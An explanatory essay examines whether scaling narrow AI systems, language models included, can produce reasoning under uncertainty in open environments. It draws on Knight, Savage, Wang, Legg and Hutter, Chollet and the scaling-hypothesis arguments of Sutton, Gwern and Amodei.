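# Whether reasoning under uncertainty in open environments can emerge from scaling narrow AI systems

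## Narrow systems, scale and open environments

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one kind of task, such as playing chess or turning speech into text. Researchers contrast it with general intelligence, which many accounts tie to coping with surroundings that are only partly known. An *open environment* is one that may change and whose possible events, rules and tasks nobody can list in advance. A city street is open in this sense, unlike a chessboard. For several years the field has advanced largely by making its systems bigger. This has left researchers divided over whether narrow systems will be able to reason under uncertainty in open environments once they are large enough, or whether that ability requires something that size does not supply.

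### What grows when a system scales

A *narrow system* is built or trained for a single domain or a single limited objective. *Scaling* means increasing model size, training data and computation while keeping the method the same. Model size is the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Large language models typically have billions to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) traces the focus on size, data and computation to work from 2020 that identified them as the strongest influences on language model performance.

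*Emergence* is the appearance of an ability that was not a training target and that smaller versions lacked. Some definitions are looser, such as the one in *A Comprehensive Review of Large Language Models for Nanophotonics* (2026), which ties the word to complex problem-solving that the training objective did not explicitly encode. Under the stricter definition, the word fits poorly when developers train a system on thousands of games so that it will handle unfamiliar ones, because that ability was a training target. Memorisation is another complication, because a test score can rise for different reasons. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, a model may reproduce text it has memorised, recall answers because the test questions were in its training data, or have acquired a method that saves work across many tasks.

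"Scaling narrow systems alone" has at least three readings:

1. Enlarging a single-domain system, such as a Go engine or a driving system.
2. Enlarging a model that developers train to predict broad data, such as the text of books and web pages.
3. Enlarging such a model and adding reinforcement learning in many environments, with tools and memory. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that actions which earned reward become more likely. Memory can be as simple as a note that the system saves during one task and reads during the next.

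The answer may well depend on the kind of system being scaled. A Go engine trains only on Go, however much training it gets. A language model trained on broad text has seen many accounts of people dealing with the unexpected. A model trained by reinforcement learning in many environments has also had practice adapting to new ones itself. Its success would be hard to credit to scale alone, because people chose the environments, the tools and the form of the memory, partly to make the system adaptable. That success would not show that a bigger Go engine could do the same, nor would a Go engine's failure show that a language model must fail.

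### Whether a language model is narrow

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a sequence of text continues. It works one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network scores the candidates for the next token, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats. The model's objective is extremely narrow but its data is extremely broad, so people who agree on every fact about the model still disagree about whether to call it narrow.

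The argument for calling a text predictor general is that almost any task can be written as a prompt (the text a user supplies) whose best continuation is the right answer. For example, if a German sentence is followed by the words "In English:", predicting what comes next means translating the sentence. *Generative Linguistics* sets out this argument, by which a good enough predictor could do any task for which someone can find a suitable prompt. It also notes a gap in the argument. Some of the training text is false, and a faithful predictor will reproduce the falsehoods along with the rest. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), by contrast, treats the ability of leading models to solve a wide range of cognitive problems as beyond doubt.

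Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts what large models can do but still calls the result "broader narrow intelligence". He argues that a system bridging narrow and general intelligence should cover many tasks, adapt to new ones without a human retuning it, and change its own structure to suit the problem. In his view, scaling has done extremely well on coverage but only moderately on adaptation, since a person still picks the prompt, the material for further training and the documents to look up. He thinks it has achieved almost nothing on structure. His example is a transformer (the usual network design for language) with 70 billion parameters, which remains a transformer even where a simple decision tree would do better.

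The structural demand is the weakest of the three, because an open environment tests what a system does, and a system can change what it does while its layout stays fixed. Kriuk's measure, the number of settings that humans must choose, reflects dependence on engineers more directly than it reflects the ability to cope with surprise. His point about adaptation is harder to dismiss. If a person has to notice that the task has changed and write a new prompt, the person has done the part that an open environment makes difficult.

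Developers call a model's initial training on broad data *pre-training* and any later training *post-training*, which often involves reinforcement learning or practice on written-out reasoning. *In-context learning* is adaptation to information in the current input without any change to the weights, as when a user shows the model three examples of an invented code and it decodes a fourth. *Meta-learning* is training over many tasks so that the system can learn a new one quickly. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it encounters in use, as when a driving system trained in a dry city encounters snow. A system that relies on future cases following the regularities of its training data makes a *closed-world assumption*, which distribution shift exposes.

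### Chance, ignorance and the unknown

There are several kinds of uncertainty, and more information helps with only some of them. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses examples to distinguish them. When a fair die is thrown, the chance of a six is one in six, and studying past throws does not improve that estimate. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance.

Two men have to bet on the next ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls. The first knows only that the urn holds both colours, so he must treat them as equally likely. The second knows that there are three red balls to every black one, so he puts the chance of red at 75 per cent. The first man has *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, about the mix of balls. Counting them would remove it, leaving both men uncertain only because the draw is random.

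Knight was mainly interested in a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his factory. The manufacturer can work out some of the costs, but his situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Knight proposed to keep "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which later writers call *Knightian* uncertainty. The economist John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He wrote that roulette was not uncertain in this sense and that the weather was only moderately so. He considered the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain, writing that "we simply do not know."

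Neither Knight nor Keynes thought the boundary between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Fire insurance lies between the two, because no two buildings are exactly alike but insurers still group them. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, likewise reads Keynes as treating uncertainty as a matter of degree. Knight also conceded that a manufacturer forms an estimate, judges how good it is, and in a single isolated decision acts on it just as he would on a measured risk. A defender of probability could therefore ask what the distinction changes in practice. Part of the answer is that it affects how far to trust a number when conditions change. Knight observed that confidence that past proportions will hold in future rests on a prior judgment that the statistics themselves do not provide. Keynes thought that people routinely make this judgment too generously and treat the present as a better guide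 to the future than experience warrants, a habit that in machine learning would count as a closed-world assumption.

Recent papers use "Knightian uncertainty" in different senses. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) uses it to mean epistemic uncertainty. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) reserves it for cases where no single precise probability distribution is justified. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) restricts it to events that can be listed but not assigned probabilities, and uses "radical uncertainty" for conditions in which nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. The broad sense, any uncertainty without a well-founded probability, covers both of the cases in *Dark Speculation*. The distinction is still useful, because being unable to assign an event a probability and being unable to conceive of it call for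 different remedies.

### Small worlds and large ones

The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty puts possibilities first. Its founder, the American statistician Leonard Savage, introduced it with an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, lays out the acts, the states of the world and the consequences:

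| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

Once the table is complete, the cook can assign probabilities to the columns and values to the outcomes, then choose. Breaking the egg into a saucer first lets the cook check it, but leaves a saucer to wash. Savage anticipated the objection that the cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette. He replied that the cook can add that question to the table, giving it four states instead of two, which works as long as somebody has thought of the question.

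Savage linked this way of deciding to the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with the advice to cross bridges when one comes to them. Taken to its limit, looking first would mean choosing one plan for the rest of one's life in view of every possible state of the world. He called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought people could not do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead confine their attention to a *small world*, a simplified problem in which looking ahead is feasible. He admitted he had no general rule for choosing such worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the bridge proverb to define a large world as one with some bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them.

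Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that many economists have since forgotten the restriction. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but they do not require the underlying beliefs to be accurate. Binmore reads the theory as assuming that the person has already considered every piece of information that might arrive and adjusted her beliefs to fit. This is hopeless in science, where, he writes, nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that speeds near that of light might not simply add up.

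Savage's chess example and Binmore's Newton example are large in different ways. The rules of chess generate every possible position, but there are too many to examine, so a bigger computer helps by getting further through them. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition. Newton's list of possibilities was missing an entry, and searching the list more thoroughly would not have supplied it. It is much less clear whether scale can help with that problem.

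### The swapped coin

*Bayesian updating* is the rule by which Savage's theory revises beliefs. A learner starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of explanations it is able to consider, and gives each a weight, its prior probability. When data arrive, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales so that the weights again sum to one. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$:

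$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Suppose a learner watches a coin of unknown bias. It assumes the bias is fixed and gives every value between 0 and 1 equal prior weight. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the weight on a bias $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}$, and averaging over all biases gives a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ that the next toss lands heads. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the prediction is 91/102, about 0.89, which is sensible.

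Suppose someone then secretly swaps the coin, and the next 20 tosses give 2 heads. The learner pools all its data, 92 heads in 120 tosses, and predicts heads with probability 93/122, about 0.76, even though the new coin has come up heads only one time in ten. The learner's arithmetic is correct, but its hypothesis class didn't include a changed coin. That possibility therefore started with a weight of zero, and because updating only multiplies the weight, no evidence could raise it.

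A second learner also considers the hypothesis that somebody swapped the coin after toss 100 for another of unknown bias. Under this hypothesis, only the last 20 tosses bear on the new coin, and the prediction is 3/22, about 0.14. The data favour the swap over the fixed coin by about 30 billion to one, so even with a prior probability of one in a million, the swap would now be nearly certain. The learner doesn't need to know in advance when the swap would happen. If it spreads the swap hypothesis evenly over all 119 gaps between tosses, the data still favour a swap by more than 200 million to one.

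More computation would not improve the first learner's predictions, because its sum is already exact. More data from the old coin would make its predictions after the swap worse, because a longer record of outdated conditions slows its adjustment. If it had seen 900 heads in 1,000 tosses before the swap, the same 20 tosses would have moved its prediction only to 903/1022, about 0.88.

Before the swap, the first learner's model gave a probability of less than two in a trillion to exactly 2 heads in the next 20 tosses. A statistician who saw that figure would suspect the model. But checking whether results are too improbable under a model is a separate step from updating within it, and the check does not provide an alternative model. The second learner has blind spots too. If the person calling out the results began to lie on every third toss, a hypothesis about swapped coins would fit badly,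 and somebody would have to propose that the caller was lying.

A neural network's hypothesis class is hard to state because the network contains no written list of hypotheses. Roughly, the class is the range of patterns that training has prepared the network to pick up. A language model with all 120 tosses in its prompt would have to handle the swap by in-context learning. If its training had included many sequences in which a coin changed partway through, that training would have been a form of meta-learning, and a prediction near 0.14 would be unsurprising. But because the training would have covered this kind of change, the success would not show how the model handles a kind of change that its training never included.

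## Why coping with an uncertain, changing world is taken as a mark of general intelligence

The learner that never considered a swapped coin did its arithmetic correctly but predicted badly. Whether that counts as a lack of intelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions. In many of them, adjusting to unforeseen conditions is central. The idea is older than computers. Alfred Binet, who helped create the first intelligence tests, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances", and in 1937 the psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems.

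In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) worked from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and others. They reasoned that the stress on learning and adaptation implies an environment that the individual does not fully know and that may present situations nobody could have anticipated. They argued that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played at his level, would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

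Wang gives another reason, which applies particularly to machines. People have fairly similar innate abilities, so a person who solves more problems on an intelligence test is probably a better learner. That inference fails for a computer, because a programmer can build it to answer exactly the kinds of question on the test. It may then score highly but be unable to do or learn anything else.

### Too little knowledge and too little time

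Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". For a given problem, a system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. In his account, an intelligent system normally works without one or the other.

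The system must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory, and it must manage these limits itself. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, contrasts this with a computer writing a file to a full disk, where the user has to decide what to delete.

Wang also requires the system to work in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value as time passes. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds usually gives the user no answer after two seconds and no better answer after seven. Wang's system would have to give the best answer it could find before the deadline.

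Finally, the system must be open, meaning that it can restrict the form of its input but not the content. A machine without a camera cannot take in pictures, for example, but an open system must still respond sensibly when new information contradicts its beliefs or a new task is beyond its skills. The coin learner adapted in a weak sense, but it could not allow for a second coin.

A fixed solver does not meet this definition, however skilled it is. In conventional computing, a programmer describes the problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm that carries out the mapping, and implements it. The machine then always responds to the same input in the same way. Wang says that the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which in animals people call instinct. Faster hardware would make Deep Blue a stronger player, but its ability would still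 not change as it played.

Wang thinks fixed solvers are simpler and more efficient than adaptive systems in a stable environment, and that neither kind works in a completely unpredictable one. Adaptation helps only where conditions change, but not too fast or too radically. Even there it can fail, and Wang counts an adjustment as adaptive if it was reasonable given the system's past experience, whether or not it turns out well.

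Legg and Hutter illustrate the same gap between intelligence and success with an example. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Answering "Yes" wins the note, so any sensible person will have settled on "Yes" by the thirteenth, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. Someone who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive.

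Xu (2024), who is also at Temple, keeps most of Wang's account but separates intelligence from general intelligence. His paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with limited computational resources, and general intelligence as the ability to adapt to an open environment. He stresses that change in an open environment may overturn regularities the system had relied on. Limited resources become insufficient in such an environment, so Xu regards his definition of general intelligence as almost equivalent to Wang's definition of intelligence.

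The classification of ordinary machine learning depends on the difference between "limited" and "insufficient" resources. A system with limited resources can have enough for every task it accepts if it rejects the rest. Xu therefore counts a neural network as intelligent while it is learning, but typically not at test time, when it only applies what it learned. Xu does not count brute-force search as intelligent, because it never learns.

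Xu treats it as an axiom that general intelligence requires learning, which he considers too intuitive to need much argument. He leaves open which other principles, such as reasoning or planning, it requires. Anyone who defines intelligence by performance will reject the axiom, so it cannot settle the dispute with them. But Xu also argues that adaptation is a better test of intelligence than having many skills, because a system that adapts to an open environment can learn a wide range of tasks, whereas programmers may have told a system with many skills how to do each one.

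"Adaptation" is a loose word. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, points out that sand "adapts" to the bucket it is poured into, and that species adapt through blind variation and selection. He considers Wang's definition the most important so far, but would add that the agent, or someone else, must be able to place arbitrary constraints on how it adapts, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Such constraints cannot be placed on evolution.

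Thórisson also argues that novelty calls for generality. Even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting variables for anyone to compute the right responses in advance and store them in a table. Most of what the walker meets resembles what she met yesterday, but never exactly, and sometimes the difference is large, so she has to work out some responses on the spot. His amendment matters in practice because it rules out a system that merely changes with its data, regardless of what anyone wants it to do.

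### An average over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter give the idea a mathematical form. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a better guess may be zero or two, and an intelligent agent would notice the bias after some rounds and switch.

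The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then its average performance over all environments of a very large class, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
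- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the capital Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

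Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million.

The agent faces uncertainty because it is not told which environment it is in. The same agent faces all of them and has only its history to go on, so it can score well only by learning which one it is in as it acts. The environment itself can also behave randomly, because $\mu$ gives probabilities rather than fixed outcomes.

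The weights can also serve as prior probabilities. Legg and Hutter describe an ideal agent, AIXI, that begins with a prior of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ on every environment in $E$, updates on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its hypothesis class contains swapped coins, lying callers and every other computable arrangement, so AIXI can consider the possibilities that the coin learner left out. But no computer can run AIXI, because $K$ is not computable. Even if it were, calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible. AIXI also cannot represent Knightian uncertainty, because it assigns a definite probability to every environment it considers.

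Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does extremely well in one complex environment, which has a small weight, and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought, takes the best-looking action nine times in ten, and otherwise tries a random one.

The preference for simple environments rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, where $k$ is the position in the sequence, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter take the general preference for 10 as evidence that using the razor is part of intelligence.

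*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to the razor as a basis for the measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score under the measure depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A program describing a busy street would presumably be far longer than 100 bits. An agent could therefore score highly and still cope poorly with the kind of environment people usually have in mind when they call intelligence general.

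Another problem is that the choice of reference machine can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, chess and a coin game. A chess engine earns a reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the coin game, while a simple learner earns 0.8 in the coin game and nothing at chess. On one machine, the coin game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 20, so the learner's score is about 800 times the engine's. On another machine, which has the rules of chess built in, chess takes only 2 bits and the coin game still takes 10, so the same engine scores 0.25, which is 320 times the learner's score.

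Legg and Hutter acknowledged this dependence but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. Later work was less reassuring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that, for prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. No comparable guarantee exists for AIXI. A predictor sees what happens whatever it guessed, whereas an agent learns little about actions it never tries. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe reference machines that make AIXI misbehave drastically, and call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that restricting the choice to natural machines does not help much, because somebody still has to choose the machine that defines what is natural.

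Wang's main objection concerns resources. Legg and Hutter had called resource limits in a definition of intelligence either superfluous or wrong. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Wang answers that every intelligence test has a time limit, explicit or implicit, and that people do not usually consider checking every possibility and picking the best to be intelligent. He adds in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that giving a limited system more resources need not make it converge on an unlimited one. If he is right, adding computation to a real system may not bring it any closer to AIXI.

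He also objects that an agent's actions cannot change a computable environment, but this objection is weaker because $\mu$ depends on the whole history, including those actions. $E$ therefore includes environments that react to the agent or change their behaviour after a thousand steps.

### Skill and the practice behind it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), from which the ARC-AGI tests later grew, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, relative to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system knew or had built in at the outset, and experience is the practice it has had. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the tasks go beyond what the priors and experience prepared it for. Uncertainty enters the definition through generalisation difficulty, because a task that closely repeats the practice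 material demands little generalisation.

Two systems might play the same card game and each win 80 of 100 games against the same opponents. The first began with only a general grasp of cards and turns, and has played 200 games. The second has played 20 million, and its designers gave it a table of strong opening moves. They would score the same on a test of performance, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, because it reached the same skill with much less practice and built-in knowledge.

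If the rules change so that low cards beat high ones, the first system will probably recover within a few hundred games, while the second may need millions more. The second might recover quickly, however, if its 20 million games included many variants of the rules. Chollet would count those variants as experience, so adapting to one more would involve less generalisation. He warns more generally that unlimited priors or experience can produce high skill in any number of tasks with little or no power to generalise.

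Legg and Hutter's measure would distinguish these two systems only if the practice takes place within the environment, where a slow learner loses reward while it learns and so scores lower. If the practice takes place beforehand, as most of a pre-trained language model's learning does, the agent $\pi$ starts with the skill, and its score doesn't depend on how it acquired it.

How much prior knowledge and experience to discount when measuring intelligence is an open question. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates Chollet's definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors needed to acquire them, and notes that researchers can quantify these terms in different ways. A strict measure would count all of a language model's training text as experience, which would make the model look inefficient at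 acquiring almost any skill. A lenient measure would treat that text like the knowledge an adult brings to a new job and count only the practice on the new task. The two measures could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as questions and answers, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

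### Definitions by performance and by paid work

Other definitions are based mostly or entirely on what a system can do, rather than on how it came to do it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) survey several of these in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, calls a system AGI if it performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level. "A Definition of AGI" (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires a system to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

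Xu reads Morris and colleagues as focusing on the problems a system can solve rather than the mechanisms inside it. Definitions like these can still include learning as one ability among many, since a well-educated adult can learn new things. The "Sparks of AGI" paper, which Xu also quotes, lists learning from experience alongside reasoning and planning. If a definition combined these abilities into a single score, a system could make up for weakness in one with strength in the others.

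Economic definitions limit the tasks to those that people pay for. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition includes adaptation as a criterion.

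Wang accepts that such tasks have practical value but asks why they, and not others, should require intelligence, which a list of tasks cannot explain. Such a list is also subject to the AI effect, in which people stop seeing a problem as requiring intelligence once a machine has solved it. *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls this reaction fair because a machine with a complete procedure for a problem needs only computation to solve it.

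Defenders of the economic definition can reasonably reply that much paid work takes place in open environments, so a machine that could replace plumbers or nurses would have to handle leaks and patients unlike any it had seen before. On this view, a definition does not need to mention coping with surprise because the jobs already require it. The reply works less well where employers can remove the surprises, for instance by standardising the work and passing unusual cases to a person. A machine might then do most of the work by value while people handled whatever was new.

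### Experts who are never surprised

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that dealing with scarce knowledge and resources is a key marker of intelligence, but they think his definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. One kind, "Resilient Experts", has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely faces such scarcity. A bee, for example, navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a running record of its own movement. It seldom lacks a way to find its route, but Crosby and Shevlin still consider it intelligent.

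"Fragile Geniuses" have the opposite problem. A composer might write brilliant symphonies but be unable to feed or clothe himself reliably. Crosby and Shevlin argue that most people are fragile in this way, because they would struggle to find food or treat an injury without the knowledge and technology of their culture. They propose giving more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve, while keeping uncertainty and scarcity as the unifying theme.

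Wang can partly answer the bee example, because his condition applies to a system's overall situation and allows for some tasks in which the system has all it needs. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this answer and imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain, who would be hard to call unintelligent. But such an expert copes only while the world stays within what the expert has prepared for, and nobody can guarantee that in an open environment. Their objection is therefore stronger against defining intelligence as adaptation than against the claim that open environments require adaptation.

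Goldfeder and colleagues, among them the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the word "general". They argue that humans seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots, and that they are good at little beyond what mattered for their survival. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess and looks good only in comparison with other people, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better.

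Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but argue that it would be irrelevant even if true, because people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time, memory and attention they actually have.

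The chess example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw from it. It compares finished skill, but a program that learns chess by playing against itself goes through far more games than Carlsen could play in a lifetime. By Chollet's standard, Carlsen may well be the better learner, even though the program plays better. An open environment also doesn't contain every computable problem. A person who can deal with an unfamiliar city has coped with an open environment, even if she would be helpless in most of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum.

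Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no single learning method is best for every problem, and conclude that truly general intelligence is not feasible. This is an argument against expecting one system to be the best at everything. But Legg and Hutter require only a high weighted average of performance across environments, which an agent can achieve even if a specialist beats it in each one.

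Goldfeder and colleagues are hostile to generality but keep adaptation as a goal. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything people can do and to perform useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They describe Chollet's definition as the closest to theirs, but they would not call the result general or measure it against human intelligence.

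### One system, different verdicts

The choice of definition can decide whether a system is general or narrow with every fact about it held fixed. Consider a program that does most paid work by following an enormous set of fixed procedures, and a quick learner that has not yet trained for any job. A chess computer is included for comparison:

| System | Adapts to an open environment | Acquires skill efficiently | Does most paid work |
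|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a fixed procedure for most jobs | No | No | Yes |
| Quick learner with no training yet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess computer | No | No | No |

The fixed program is general by the economic definition, but Wang would not call it intelligent. He would call the quick learner intelligent, though it is not general by the economic definition. A large language model is harder to classify than either. It may meet at least part of Wang's definition if in-context learning counts as adaptation. If only lasting changes to the weights count, Xu's remark about systems that are intelligent in training but not afterwards applies to it.

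The choice of definition also affects what counts as progress. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten times as much data and it can then do twice as many jobs. By the economic definition, it has moved a long way towards general intelligence. By Chollet's, it may have become less intelligent, if the extra skill came from covering more cases in training rather than learning more from each. By Wang's, progress depends on whether the larger model handles a task nobody prepared it for better than the smaller one did, which the number of jobs doesn't show.

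## The case that scale is enough

Defenders of scaling expect larger models to make progress even by Wang's standard. They hold that a large enough network, trained on varied enough data, will learn to handle unfamiliar situations without researchers inventing a separate method for it. Their case is partly historical and partly a mathematical account of how a system trained only to predict could come to weigh evidence.

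### The scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers have often built their own knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while, but progress then levels off and a rival approach based on search, learning and more computation overtakes theirs. The chess program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed many computer chess researchers. However, chess suits the argument better than an open environment would, because its rules fix all the possibilities in advance.

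In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it only to predict internet text, yet given a few examples in the prompt, it could do some arithmetic, translate, and unscramble anagrams. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern took this as evidence that meta-learning can appear without anyone designing for it. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can keep enlarging it and more sophisticated behaviour will appear, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

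Gwern bases the argument on how hard a language model's last errors are to remove. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits, so it is 1 bit if the model gave the right answer a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it gave one quarter. Guessing at random gives a penalty of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning words lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, while people reach about 0.7. Gwern attributes the remaining gap to everything that is hard to learn, such as knowing that ice cream put in a freezer will not melt, or that a character who died ten sentences ago cannot speak. If only understanding can remove those errors, a model needs understanding to reach a low enough penalty.

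Gwern had long found the argument unconvincing because it is conditional. A model might have needed more text than exists to reach such a low penalty, or it might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because its penalty kept falling along the predicted curve while new abilities appeared.

However, the average penalty is a poor guide to how a model handles surprises. By Gwern's own estimate, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the penalty by less than 0.02 bits per character, and subtler errors of fact and logic add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A model could therefore improve noticeably on rare situations, or fail to, with hardly any change in its average penalty.

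Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 (*Dario Amodei*) that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017. Under that hypothesis, clever techniques matter little, and the important factors are the amount of computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. He reported that reinforcement learning now scales as pre-training did, with scores on a wide variety of tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

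Amodei thinks broad training is a large part of why models generalise. GPT-1 was trained on fiction and was poor at predicting other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2, trained on a wide sample of the web, began to generalise. He expects the same from reinforcement learning as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies build practice environments for individual office programs if a model can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, since nobody could cover every skill.

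He concedes that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no person reads trillions of words. He guesses that pre-training falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. If so, much of a model's training text resembles what a person is born with, and counting it that way instead of as experience is the lenient way to apply Chollet's definition. For learning on the job, he relies mainly on in-context learning. A programmer may need six months to get to know a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context. He thinks pre-training, reinforcement learning and in-context learning may together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he allows that there may be gaps.

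Amodei's company sells such models, and some of his evidence comes from inside the company. His version of the argument also uses the third reading of scaling, in which developers add reinforcement learning in many environments, so it does not apply to a larger Go engine.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation, but only up to the limits of the internet, and that they are also a way of putting in human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Someone can therefore accept his essay but reject the claim that scaling text prediction is enough.

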